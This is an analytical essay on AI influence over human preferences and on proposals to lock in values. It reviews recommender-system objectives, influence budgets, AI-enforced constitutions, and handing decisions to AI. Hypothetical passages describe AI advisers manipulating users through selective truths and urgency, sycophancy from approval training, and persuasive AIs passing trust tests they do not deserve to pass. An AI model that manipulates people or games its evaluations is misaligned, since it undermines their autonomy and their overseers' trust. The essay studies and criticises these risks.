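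### Removing the incentive without resisting change

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it. A person's political beliefs are an example. They calculate a system's reward as if its actions had no effect on the delicate part, rather than penalizing the system for changing it. They call this a path-specific objective because it counts only the effects that reach the reward by causal paths that avoid the delicate part.

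In a simple example, a system has to fetch an ice cream, and a person is blocking the short path. Taking the short path is worth 10 points, while the long path is worth only 1 because the ice cream melts. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A system with a path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

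For Omar, the recommender would score every post as if his taste were still 0.5. Ten steps of poker would then score 5, the same as an even mix, so the recommender would gain nothing by pushing him or by resisting his colleague's influence. Krueger and colleagues had already distinguished having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They thought the first was often better, because it doesn't stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments. Having no incentive either way comes closer than a penalty does to what Nora Ammann asked of AI systems, that they neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

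But a system with no incentive to change someone may change them anyway. Suppose Omar's taste for poker starts at 0.51. If the recommender treats it as fixed at 0.51, ten steps of poker score 5.1 and an even mix scores 5, so it shows him only poker. His real taste then climbs to 0.96, just as it would if the recommender had an incentive to raise it.

Farquhar and colleagues saw something similar when they tested their method in the simulated news service. They compared three ways of filling in the users' imagined preferences: simulating a harmless policy, assuming a rule for how preferences develop naturally, and freezing preferences at their starting point. All three slowed the drift with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

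The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and hear from many sides. Values might be less stable. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people's priorities shifted briefly after they talked with an AI instructed not to recommend anything.

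### Whose preferences should count

A more basic question is which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, whom a recommender can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later one at 100. The system's total is therefore 0 after two steps and 100 after three.

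In a broad class of cases, the best policies provably change a person's preferences. Suppose a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after switching. If the system can earn clearly more per step after the switch than any policy could earn without it, and the system plans far enough ahead, then every best policy causes the switch. The loss from switching happens once, while the gain comes at every step. If the switch loses 50 points and then gains half a point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 100 steps.

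A shorter planning horizon doesn't always help. A recommender that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, even though users then lose trust in it and click less. Planning further ahead would let it account for that later drop in clicks, which is partly why YouTube explored doing so.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | How it judges what the system does | Main weakness |
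|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing them, as with Bob |
| Final reward | By their preferences at the end | Ignores any objections they had earlier |
| Initial reward | By their preferences at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping them do better than that |
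| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By their immediate reaction | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| Unambiguous improvement | By every set of preferences they could come to have, all of which must rate it at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

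Final reward is the mathematical version of asking for approval afterwards and has the same fault, because it allows the system to do anything that leaves the person pleased. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles final reward, which would help explain sycophancy.

Of the eight objectives, initial reward is the closest to early value commitment. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy keeps him one. If he recovers, the best policy turns him back into one, whatever he now wants. Updating the system's record of his preferences may not solve this, because while the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist, his preferences will still be those of a conspiracy theorist.

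Serving someone's initial preferences can also change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates it and loses the ambition, but the system keeps him at it because he started out wanting it. Someone drafting an early commitment would therefore have to decide whether it required pursuing a person's present values or preserving them.

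Unambiguous improvement avoids these outcomes, but it can rule out acting at all. Bob now wants never to see conspiracy theories, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would always want to see them, so inaction is the only policy that neither version of him would object to. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective is right for every case. But they point out that people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without one, and hope that AI systems could too.

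### Limiting influence with a budget

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They compare the preferences a person can be expected to have at each step under the system with those expected under a reference policy. The distance between the two is the gap for that step. They then set two limits:

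- a cumulative bound, which caps the sum of the gaps over the whole period
- a per-step bound, which caps the gap at any one step

Suppose Omar's reference policy is the even mix and the cumulative bound is 0.75. The recommender can show him an even mix for the first four steps and only poker for the last six. The gaps then grow from 0 to 0.25 and add up to 0.75, and the recommender earns 5.75 clicks, the most it can get within the bound. A system that gains from influence will tend to use all the influence it is allowed. Omar's taste for poker will still be high after the tenth step, when the counting stops.

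Kanwal and Tran intend the per-step bound to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula limits only how far preferences are from the reference. With a bound of 0.2, Omar's taste could jump from 0.5 to 0.7 in one step, but pushing it by 0.05 a step would break the bound at the sixth step. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

The formula also compares averages, so it can miss large changes in taste. If a recommender were equally likely to drive Omar's taste to 0.95 or to 0.05, his expected taste would still be 0.5, and the gap would be zero. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging those distances would fix this.

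The budget is one of five conditions in the proposal. Another is that a system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This condition would count against the political chatbots that persuaded people partly with false claims, but not against the adviser that told Marta only carefully chosen truths. A third condition is that the person should endorse the course of events when looking back. A manipulator could produce that endorsement, but a tight budget would leave less room to do so, so the two conditions work better together than alone.

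The reference policy can be something other than inaction. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the pupil's development with how the pupil would have developed under a human tutor. They accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. In Omar's case, the reference policy might therefore be what a good counsellor would do, which would let the recommender help him. But choosing the counsellor then settles most of the moral question, and the mathematics only measures how closely the system follows that choice.

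### Whether a budget would freeze preferences

Tomašev and colleagues build on *Constructive Alignment* but warn against holding people to their past values. In their model, assistants slow their users' adaptation to changing circumstances. If a society's norms respond to what its members value, the norms also change more slowly, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation. By their formula, if institutions follow public opinion as quickly as people learn from circumstances, norms without assistants change at half the pace that outside forces such as technology would otherwise set. Assistants at the model's standard settings reduce this from half to a third.

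This is an argument against limiting influence only if influence is measured from a fixed baseline. In the model, circumstances move by 0.002 a step, and the assistant puts users an extra 20 steps behind, which leaves them 0.04 away from where they would have been without it. A budget that used this moving baseline would count the delay as influence at every step and penalize the assistant for it. A budget with a fixed baseline would encourage the assistant to hold people back.

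Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant whose influence weakens when its user's values no longer suit the circumstances. In simulation, this lets people adapt faster after a sudden change, especially if the assistant also updates its record of their values more quickly. But this design requires knowing which values suit the circumstances, which the simulation specifies but people in real life disagree about. A budget doesn't require this knowledge, but it requires a forecast of how people would have changed without the system.

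### What a penalty cannot distinguish

All these methods require information about what people prefer, but recommenders mostly record what people do. Carroll and colleagues (2022) assume a rule that connects preferences to clicks. Their estimates stayed fairly accurate when they deliberately used a somewhat wrong rule, but they tested this only on simulated users. A real user might click on poker posts because he is worried about his brother's gambling. Carroll and colleagues also accept that their measure tracks what drives behaviour from moment to moment and doesn't capture long-term preferences. Long-term preferences matter most for the case for early commitment.

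Even perfect knowledge of someone's preferences wouldn't be enough to distinguish education from manipulation. Daniel learned to love jazz by listening to it and Elsa learned to love it in a cult, but their preferences changed by the same amount from the same starting point. A penalty on the amount of change would treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob. The same numbers could describe a story in which the influence seems welcome, such as a child hating her first violin lesson and loving every later one, and the mathematics can't show which story is true.

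A strict penalty could even encourage a system to mislead people. Suppose Marta asks her adviser whether cows miss their calves, and a true answer, which nobody else would have given her, would lead her to sell the herd. If the adviser is heavily penalized for any change in her preferences, it does best by giving a vague answer or changing the subject. She would then keep her January values because the adviser withheld the facts. This is a small lock-in, although the company could lower the penalty next month and Marta could ask someone else. A path-specific objective wouldn't reward the evasion, because the adviser would gain nothing from keeping her preferences the same.

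None of the six papers tests its method on real users, and it isn't clear that anyone else has. Krueger and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues, Tomašev and colleagues and the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues rely on simulations, the 2024 paper uses small invented examples, and Kanwal and Tran report no experiments. Suitable data are also scarce. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) says that existing benchmarks mainly offer snapshots of users' preferences, and its own method for fitting language models to individual users assumes that those preferences stay fixed.

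Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper also proposes a more modest use for these measures. Before releasing a recommender, a company would estimate its effect on users' preferences and look more closely if the predicted preferences were far from the baseline. This doesn't require an exact penalty weight, and it leaves people to judge whether a change is education or manipulation. Before the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, such a forecast might have led OpenAI to take its testers' doubts more seriously.

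## Feasibility: what an early commitment could fix and whether it would hold

A company that limits how far its AI may change people's preferences can drop the limit a month later. People who favour early value commitment want commitments that last much longer, and the strongest version anyone has worked out relies on AI to keep values from changing.

### How AI could enforce fixed values

Will MacAskill describes a scheme in an essay for Forethought in which a dominant power has an AGI enforce the power's constitution. Because the AGI may change as it learns on the job, the power reloads the original to check later versions. The AGI could govern directly, or the power could build all military and police robots to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from making disloyal robots, and to consult the AGI when the rules are unclear. The power would keep copies of the AGI in several places so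 that no single accident could destroy it. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, if each could verify that the other's robots were loyal to the treaty.

Finnveden and colleagues explain that the stored values need not decay, because a computer can keep several copies of the same data and go by the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of developing a particular error, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A fire that destroys a whole data centre breaks that assumption, so the institution would spread its copies around the world.

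An early commitment could also preserve an AI instead of a text. Officials could start up the stored AI, describe a new case and ask for a ruling, whereas nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about technologies they never saw. Officials could also give several copies of the AI the same facts in different orders. If the rulings differed, something irrelevant would be influencing them.

Even with perfect storage, an AI has to keep learning about a changing world to be useful. If its values are spread through the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, something it learns could change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting AIs often to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and having copies with different backgrounds vote on decisions. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all internal drift,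 but they are less sure of this than of the storage, and they can't rule out every source of drift.

All this is easier for an institution with no serious rivals. It can ban competing AIs, so its own AIs only need to be about as capable as people, and it can take years to inspect a system before trusting it. But Goldstein and Salib object in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that no institution in history has been this dominant, and that elections, rights and divided powers all make it harder for one to emerge. MacAskill thinks AI could make such dominance possible, because rapidly accelerating progress might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Without a dominant power, a single country could still commit itself to certain values, but they would last only as long as it could hold off other countries.

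Even a dominant institution's own values might conflict. Finnveden and colleagues imagine one that aims to stay in power, do what its people want and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology leads people to want a different institution, it has to sacrifice one of these aims. Persuasive AI could be that technology. The institution could censor the persuaders, which would interfere with people's beliefs, or obey people whose wishes the persuaders had already changed.

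### Fixing values in one's own mind

People might also be able to fix their own values without a government. They can already change their preferences, but only clumsily, by finding new friends, meditating or taking drugs. MacAskill expects much more precise control in future. This would be easiest for digital people (minds that run as software), though changes to the brain might eventually allow it for biological people too. Marta could then make herself unable to stop caring about the farm.

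Some of these changes would be self-reinforcing. MacAskill gives the example of a person who chooses to want to obey a favourite religious teacher, and also to want to keep that desire. This fixes the person's obedience but not what the teacher will demand, so anyone who could influence the teacher would also control the pupil. Not everyone who made such a change would choose it freely. MacAskill expects that communities might press their members to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of views the community considers, for example, racist or communist, and refusing could look like sympathy for those views.

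### A fixed goal and a flawed argument

Wei Dai has described how a civilization could lose what it cares about while its official values stay the same. He imagines one that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. It makes hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure for the resources used. One of its AIs then finds a convincing but wrong argument that a new design would be twice as efficient. Nobody notices the error, because AIs throughout the civilization share the flaw in reasoning that makes the argument convincing. The civilization switches to the new design and fills its part of the universe with something other than pleasure.

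The safeguards might not prevent this even if they all worked. Error correction would preserve the goal perfectly. The reloaded original would probably have the same flaw and approve the new design, and so would a majority of its copies. Five copies are much safer than one only if their errors are independent, and a shared flaw would lead all five to make the same error.

Something similar could happen to Marta after she has made herself unable to stop caring about the farm. Her adviser tells her that milk prices will bankrupt her within two years and that she can save the land only by selling the herd. The forecast is wrong, but she can't find the mistake, so she sells. She has kept her value and acquired only a false belief, but because she is devoted to the farm, that belief was enough to make her do what the adviser wanted.

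Committing to a more specific goal, such as producing one particular design of hedonium, might leave the civilization less room for interpretation. But Dai points out that the first design might be poor, and that a bad argument could still mislead the civilization about how to get more of it. His example is a mistaken argument for making deals with civilizations elsewhere in the multiverse.

Someone replied to him that a civilization could work through important arguments again under many different conditions and have many different people and AIs review them. This would help if the reviewers differed enough not to share the flaw. The respondent thought that competent civilizations would probably get things right eventually, at least where there is a right answer, if they had plenty of time and were really open-minded, but was more pessimistic about civilizations strongly attached to their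 current views. A civilization that had committed early would probably be one of those.

A civilization could also try to keep dangerous arguments from arising. Finnveden and colleagues mention halting progress in philosophy as an extreme option, in which most AIs would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would work on ethics. Dai doubts that technology and philosophy are so separate, since people often have to answer philosophical questions to use a new technology safely. He also thinks the feasibility of lock-in matters less than how much value it would lose. If the only method that works loses 99% of the future's potential value, few people would want it. In that case, the fourth premise of the argument for early commitment, that committing would prevent corruption, could be true while the fifth, that it would preserve more value than it loses, was false.

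### Whether protection would arrive in time

Changing people's minds requires far less of an AI than protecting their values does. The AI that beat elite debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues didn't have to be trustworthy or control the police, but an AI that enforced a commitment to values would need to be both capable and trusted. Finnveden and colleagues note that developing AI with the right stabilizing features could take longer than developing AGI, so they don't claim that highly stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists. People might therefore live with very persuasive AI for years before they could build protection against it.

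Setting up the protection could also expose people to the danger it is meant to prevent. To store complicated values accurately, an AI might talk at length with the institution's founders about how to apply them in many kinds of difficult cases. But *Deflecting the Value Compass* found that even one conversation with an AI that recommended nothing briefly shifted people's priorities. Founders who spent months discussing their deepest values with a far more capable system might store values that it had helped to change.

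People can already make vows and pass laws, but these protect poorly against a gradual change in what most people want. A weak commitment is therefore possible now, but a strong one will probably have to wait until AI influence has grown.

One way around this is to start with a weak commitment and strengthen it in stages. MacAskill calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a world government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. The process could begin before anyone has the technology to complete it, so he thinks it may already be possible.

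This is a good reason to take early, weak commitments seriously, but it applies better to keeping power than to keeping values. A government can change its policies at each stage and still keep power, but a commitment to values succeeds only if every stage passes those values on unchanged. If each stage has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five will is 59% (0.9⁵). The designers of each stage will also have lived with persuasive AI for longer than the designers of the previous one.

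MacAskill suggests the founders of the United States may have reached escape velocity without knowing it. If their country builds the first superintelligence and AI then enforces institutions based on their liberal ideas, some of their values could last an extremely long time. But he says those values have survived in modified form, including the abolition of slavery, which the original Constitution protected. A commitment strong enough to keep every value intact would have prevented abolition.

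### Fear as a reason to hurry

People who want power could use the fear of manipulation to rush others into committing. MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to give those already in power strong reasons to secure their position, at least temporarily, since a new weapon or a highly persuasive new ideology could overturn it. Widespread surveillance would help them guard against both. He thinks they could then always find a reason to hold on a little longer. Whether liberal or fascist, a government might think it reckless to risk the other system one day replacing it.

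Rulers have often treated rival ideas as a danger to be destroyed. The Catholic Church, for example, regarded heresy as a corruption from which it had to protect believers. In 1209 Pope Innocent III began a crusade to eradicate Catharism, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. According to MacAskill, about 200,000 Cathars died, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

An AI could make the same appeal to one person. Suppose Marta's AI adviser warns her that other companies' systems will soon try to manipulate her, and urges her to sign the farm over tonight to a trust controlled by the adviser's own makers. The warning may be true, but if she signs tonight, she can't first ask her brother what he thinks of the trust.

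Urgent warnings can also be honest, as flood warnings usually are. Urgency is a reason to start protection immediately, but not to make it permanent. A government that expected a wave of AI propaganda before an election could restrict it for a year and let the next parliament decide whether to extend the restriction. It would need an argument other than urgency for a permanent commitment.

### Procedures that leave values open

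Several writers propose committing early to a way of making decisions, or to the conditions for making them well, and choosing values later. The table compares five such proposals.

| Proposal | What it fixes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | No irreversible decisions until people have worked out what matters | The values they reach and how long they take |
| Viatopia | Conditions such as peace, abundance and good collective decisions | Which future society heads for |
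| Long self-correction | No extremely powerful technology until people have corrected their own flaws | Whether they succeed, and what they do afterwards |
| Hand-off | Morally reflective AIs make the most important decisions | The values those AIs reach |
| Long-term liberalism | Markets and democratic government | What people want, buy and vote for |

All five would still let people correct mistakes in their present values, so they avoid the worst fault of a substantive commitment. But a manipulator could influence the result by influencing the procedure.

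### How long people would have to reflect

The reference entry *Long reflection* quotes proposed lengths for the long reflection ranging from centuries to millions of years. Nobody knows how to prevent major change for that long. In an argument quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson points out that many small, connected choices add up within decades to changes that would be far too hard to reverse. He argues that preventing this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib similarly note that an economy growing at 3% a year would be roughly 360 times larger after two centuries. A society could reflect on such a change before it happened only by blocking ordinary growth.

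An authority strong enough to enforce a pause on irreversible actions would have great influence over the reflection it was protecting. The pause also wouldn't stop persuasion. One critic of the idea notes that people who misunderstand the world lose out in war and trade, and that Japan made no great intellectual advance during its long isolation. A society without these pressures might find it harder to notice that someone had misled it.

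A shorter reflection would need less policing. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Toby Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan, and argues that something like it needn't take long once AI can do much of the thinking. Stefan Torges's *How long is the long reflection?*, published by Forethought in November 2026, replies to this kind of optimism. Torges notes that MacAskill spoke in 2018 of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, while some now seem to think weeks or months might be enough.

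Torges thinks this confuses two processes. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs, and AI can speed it up enormously. Becoming means changing what you value and how you make decisions, and Torges argues that this takes experience and practice over roughly a human lifetime. Suppose an AI simulates Marta's next ten years a thousand times and tells her that, with enough reflection, she would give up the herd. She still wants to keep it, because she hasn't lived through whatever would change her mind. She would also have to decide which kind of reflection the AI should simulate, since different kinds might lead to different answers.

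Forecasting how someone will change can be a way of manipulating them. Torges describes a person who would become cynical if told to expect cynicism and generous if told to expect generosity. Either forecast would come true if the person heard it, so an AI that chose between them would be choosing the person's character. If Marta's adviser tells her that in ten years she will be ashamed of having kept cows, she may start to feel ashamed now.

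Torges accepts that AI could speed up the discovery of moral facts, if there are any, though people would still have to want to act on them. Beyond that, an AI can help someone only in the ways a mentor, friend or artist does. People couldn't tell from the outcome whether the AI was serving or undermining them, so they would have to judge by its methods and the quality of the relationship. An audit of the AI might help, but people would then have to decide whether to trust the audit.

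Slow reflection leaves more time for manipulation, but it at least gives people a chance to notice what is happening and object. Fast reflection requires them to accept conclusions they haven't reached themselves.

### Who decides what counts as progress

MacAskill's viatopia is a society that is on track for a nearly ideal future but hasn't decided in advance what that future is. *Viatopia and Buy-In* adds that such a society could include processes to "gently encourage" people toward a happier, freer and morally wiser world, while security measures closed off the most dangerous paths. Somebody would have to decide what counts as wiser before society had finished working it out. Marta's adviser steered her gently, and whoever controlled these processes could do the same to a whole society.

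Goldstein and Salib find another problem in MacAskill's formal definition of viatopia, which requires at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They compare two strategies. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power and has a 20% chance of creating a society that just meets this standard. In the other, liberal institutions are certain to produce a society worth 45% of the maximum. The coup is worth only 10% on average (20% of 50%), but it is the only strategy with any chance of reaching viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which strategy supporters of viatopia should prefer, and people planning a coup could easily exploit that ambiguity.

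In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Dai argues that talk of a long reflection wrongly suggests people mainly need more time to think, or aligned AI to help them think. He believes people are still too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies, partly because they have no workable moral framework, and that correcting these flaws will be a long process that may fail.

Of the five proposals, Dai's would do the most to limit AI manipulation, because people would delay building the most capable persuaders. But present systems already out-argue experts, and people manipulated each other long before AI. People would also have to agree on which of their traits are flaws. Someone who could persuade them that doubt or loyalty to family was a flaw could use the correction to corrupt their values.

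### Letting AI decide

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should eventually let AI make most of the important decisions. Keeping values much the same over very long periods would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. If values change without guidance, the ones that survive will probably be those that spread most easily. On this view, it would be better for values to change because wise and virtuous AIs have thought carefully about morality.

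Before the hand-off, the AIs would have to pass strict tests showing that they had no hidden motives, were very good at philosophy, had stable preferences and would change their minds for good reasons. They would first prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. If the hand-off came early, a legal process should allow people to take power back. Governments might also require leading AIs from several companies to agree before acting, so that no company could simply promote its own interests.

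A persuasive AI could do well on some of these tests without deserving to. One suggestion is to ask professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. They would have to judge that partly by how convincing they found the AIs' arguments, and Dai's example involves an argument that is convincing but wrong. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that AIs are already nicer, friendlier and more reflective than people. But training on human approval can make a system seem agreeable at the expense of accuracy, so this impression is weak evidence of virtue. Requiring agreement between companies would guard against one company's bias, but not against a flaw that all their systems shared. A legal right to take power back is useful only if people still want to use it after years of the AIs' influence.

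Hand-off would also leave people to decide for themselves, as Torges points out, whether to trust an AI that serves their present values, one that follows what they would value after reflection, or one that acts on moral facts they may dislike.

If the chosen AI reaches conclusions that most people reject, Goldstein and Salib say society could either force everyone to obey, which is illiberal, or let the AI argue its case in public like anyone else. They suspect the second option would have little effect, because the AI might struggle to convince people. But the persuasion experiments suggest it might convince them quite easily, whether or not it was right. In that case, letting people keep the final decision would protect them less than it seems to.

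### Keeping markets and elections

Goldstein and Salib would rather adapt existing institutions. They argue that markets and democracies have coped with upheavals such as industrialization and can cope with AI, although the rules may need radical changes. If every AI could vote, for example, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that only serve a particular person, and perhaps capping the share of votes that other AIs could have. But these limits would not stop someone from gaining power by persuading the existing voters.

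They also think that open competition between moral views tends to produce progress. A visionary who hides in the desert to avoid unwelcome moral truths will win no followers, and if he preaches to everybody instead, he may meet someone who changes his mind. Goldstein and Salib add that open exchange has to favour truth over "memetic fitness", an idea's ability to spread. AI could break this condition. In the experiments with 19 models, the changes that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. An AI preacher with a fixed goal could also talk to millions of people with no risk of being converted by any of them.

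Democracy's ability to correct errors also depends on voters. They don't need to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and vote the government out. This works for a recession or a lost war, but less well if the government's AI has changed voters' standards for what counts as going badly.

Markets have a similar weakness. Goldstein and Salib measure welfare mainly by whether people get what they prefer, so they think markets could serve people well even without moral progress. By that measure, a company that changed its customers' preferences and then satisfied the new ones would seem to have served its customers well. Goldstein and Salib accept that value lock-in would be more worrying if welfare instead consists of particular goods, such as pleasure or friendship.

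A liberal society would be much harder to capture than a single enforcing AI or a small group of founders, because a manipulator would have to influence many voters, courts, companies and newspapers. A later parliament can also repeal a bad law if enough people still object to it. But if most people get their advice from one AI system, its owner could influence voters, judges and journalists at once.

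## Ethical arguments about fixing the values of future generations

Suppose Marta becomes so afraid of her AI adviser that she protects the farm by putting it in a permanent trust that forbids any later owner from selling the herd. She also pays for an AI tutor that will raise her grandchildren to love the farm and keep them from hearing the case against dairy farming. Her daughter Lena is at university, and Lena's daughter Rosa won't be born for another ten years.

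Marta does this because she doesn't want anyone else to decide what she cares about, but she is deciding what Rosa will care about, by much the same methods. Critics can make this objection to any generation that fixes its values to escape manipulation, and the objection gets stronger as the commitment becomes more effective.

### Lewis on power between generations

C. S. Lewis's contrast between initiating children into a value and conditioning them belongs to a longer argument about power in *The Abolition of Man*. In the edition from Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2015), the argument runs roughly as follows:

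1. What we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Anyone with the money can fly, but the owners of the aeroplanes can turn passengers away, and other people may be the targets of the bombs.
2. Over long periods, it is also the power of earlier generations over later ones. With selective breeding, for example, one generation could decide what the next will be like without its consent.
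3. If one age learns to shape its descendants however it likes, it will rule every later age. Its descendants may have wonderful machines, but it will already have settled how they use them.
4. Within that age, a few hundred people will do the shaping. Lewis calls them the Conditioners.
5. The Conditioners answer to no shared standard, because they are choosing which standards everyone will have. A sense of duty can't tell them whether to preserve the sense of duty. They can only follow their impulses, which depend on such things as heredity, digestion and the weather.

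This is the reasoning behind Lewis's claim that without objective values, all shaping of other people's values is tyranny. He doesn't assume that the Conditioners would be cruel.

The first four steps of the argument don't depend on moral realism, and they apply to early commitment. Lewis notes that each generation normally limits the power of the previous generation by rebelling against its traditions. If AI enforced an early commitment, later generations might not be able to rebel.

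The fifth step applies less well, because people who want to preserve their values still have those values to guide them. Carlsmith argues that even someone who could make everyone love cruelty can refuse because they care about what would happen. Lewis would object that this person can't use their love of kindness to judge itself. Carlsmith answers that they are using their present love of kindness to judge what people should love in future, which is not circular. So Marta isn't acting on a whim, but she still has just as much power over Rosa.

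Lewis wanted people to hold on to traditional morality, and he called an open mind about its ultimate foundations "idiocy". But he thought that people who understood this morality could develop it from within, as a great poet changes a language he loves. A reformer might show that one rule conflicts with another that its defenders consider more fundamental. By Lewis's standard, a commitment that blocked such reforms would preserve one generation's understanding of morality and prevent a better one.

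### Creating people and altering them

Carlsmith thinks Lewis confuses changing someone's values with deciding who will exist. He imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips. You can divert it to another button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be glad to be alive. Diverting the boulder is very different from breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and altering her brain, because neither Alice nor Bob exists yet to have values you could override.

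Carlsmith says that our influence on future generations is almost always of this kind, because of what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that if your parents had conceived even slightly later, a different sperm would probably have fertilized the egg, and their child would have been someone else. Any large policy affects when people conceive and with whom, so it also affects who is born.

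Parfit imagines a community that uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. As a result, life is slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. Conservation would not have made the people in the worse period better off, because different people would have been born instead. If their lives are worth living, and if a choice can be wrong only when it is bad for someone, the community seems to have done nothing wrong.

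Marta could defend herself in the same way. Her trust will probably affect when Lena has children, so without it Rosa would never have existed. Rosa therefore can't complain that she would have grown up freer without it.

A few philosophers, including David Boonin, accept that such choices aren't wrong. Many others conclude that a choice can be wrong without making anyone worse off. An example from Gregory Kavka supports them. A couple signs a contract with a rich man to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave, in return for $50,000. The child's life is worth living, and that child would not have existed without the contract, but what the couple did is still outrageous. So the trust isn't acceptable just because Rosa owes her existence to it, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that it is. He accepts that people can wrong those they create, for example by giving them values they are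 unhappy to have, and he warns that it may be hard to base an ethics on the difference between creating and altering.

The defence doesn't cover Lena, because she was born before Marta set up the trust. Nor does it cover any child already alive when a society commits to its values, since that child would have existed without the commitment. The philosopher David Heyd, who thinks we can't harm people by creating them, accepts that the same choice can harm others. Burying broken glass in a wood before you conceive a child may not make your own child worse off, but a neighbour's child may still step on it.

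It also fails to cover adults who later want to revise the commitment, because an enforced commitment affects who will exist and then keeps restricting those people throughout their lives. Suppose that at forty Rosa comes to care more about the cows than the farm, and the trust's lawyers stop her from selling the herd. She already exists, and by her own standards she would be better off if they let her sell. The child in Kavka's example may exist only because of the contract, but the owner still wrongs the child every day that he refuses to free it.

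### Freedom and domination

Carlsmith also denies that people are less free when someone else has chosen their values. Suppose you learned that a powerful being had created you because you would pursue the goals you now have. You could still leave your job. Or suppose Bob's creator made him love joy, and Bob gets a machine that can produce either joy or paperclips. He will choose joy, as his creator foresaw, but he will choose it because he loves it, and nobody will force him. This is compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even though their choices have causes.

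This is a good answer to Lewis's claim that people whose values others have chosen are slaves, but a weaker defence of fixing their values permanently. Unlike Bob, who could make paperclips if he changed his mind, Rosa can't sell the herd if she changes hers. If the tutor has also made her unable to take an opposing argument seriously, it has damaged the reasoning that Carlsmith himself says her freedom consists of.

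Carlsmith also distinguishes influencing people from dominating them. He rejects Lewis's suggestion that people who sell a useful service exercise power over their customers the way a bomber or a propagandist does. He also points out that if we refused to influence later people's values, other people and blind forces such as natural selection would shape those values instead, and he doubts that either has a better claim to.

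Someone who favours early commitment could use this point to argue that if Marta doesn't shape Rosa's values, an AI company will. But Marta could try to keep the company from manipulating Rosa without deciding Rosa's values herself.

Carlsmith gives another example of when interference is justified. A Nazi is about to kill five children, and you can stop him only with a dart containing a drug that will make him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks you may fire it at him, but not at a peaceful neighbour who likes stacking boxes of paperclips in her yard. You may change the Nazi because he is about to commit murder, not because his values differ from yours. By the same reasoning, a commitment could justifiably stop later people from killing or silencing one another, but not from caring about different things.

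### People designed to approve

Will MacAskill describes a future that tests all these replies. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that after AGI most new beings will probably be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks a future dictator is more likely to design people to support him than to rule the kind of society people usually picture, as in *The Handmaid's Tale*, where much of the population secretly hates the regime. The dictator would not need to watch or control the people he designed, because he would know they would never rebel.

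These citizens had no earlier values for the dictator to override, they do what they want, and nobody threatens them. Yet Carlsmith sees a danger of tyranny in a similar case, in which a dictator fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime.

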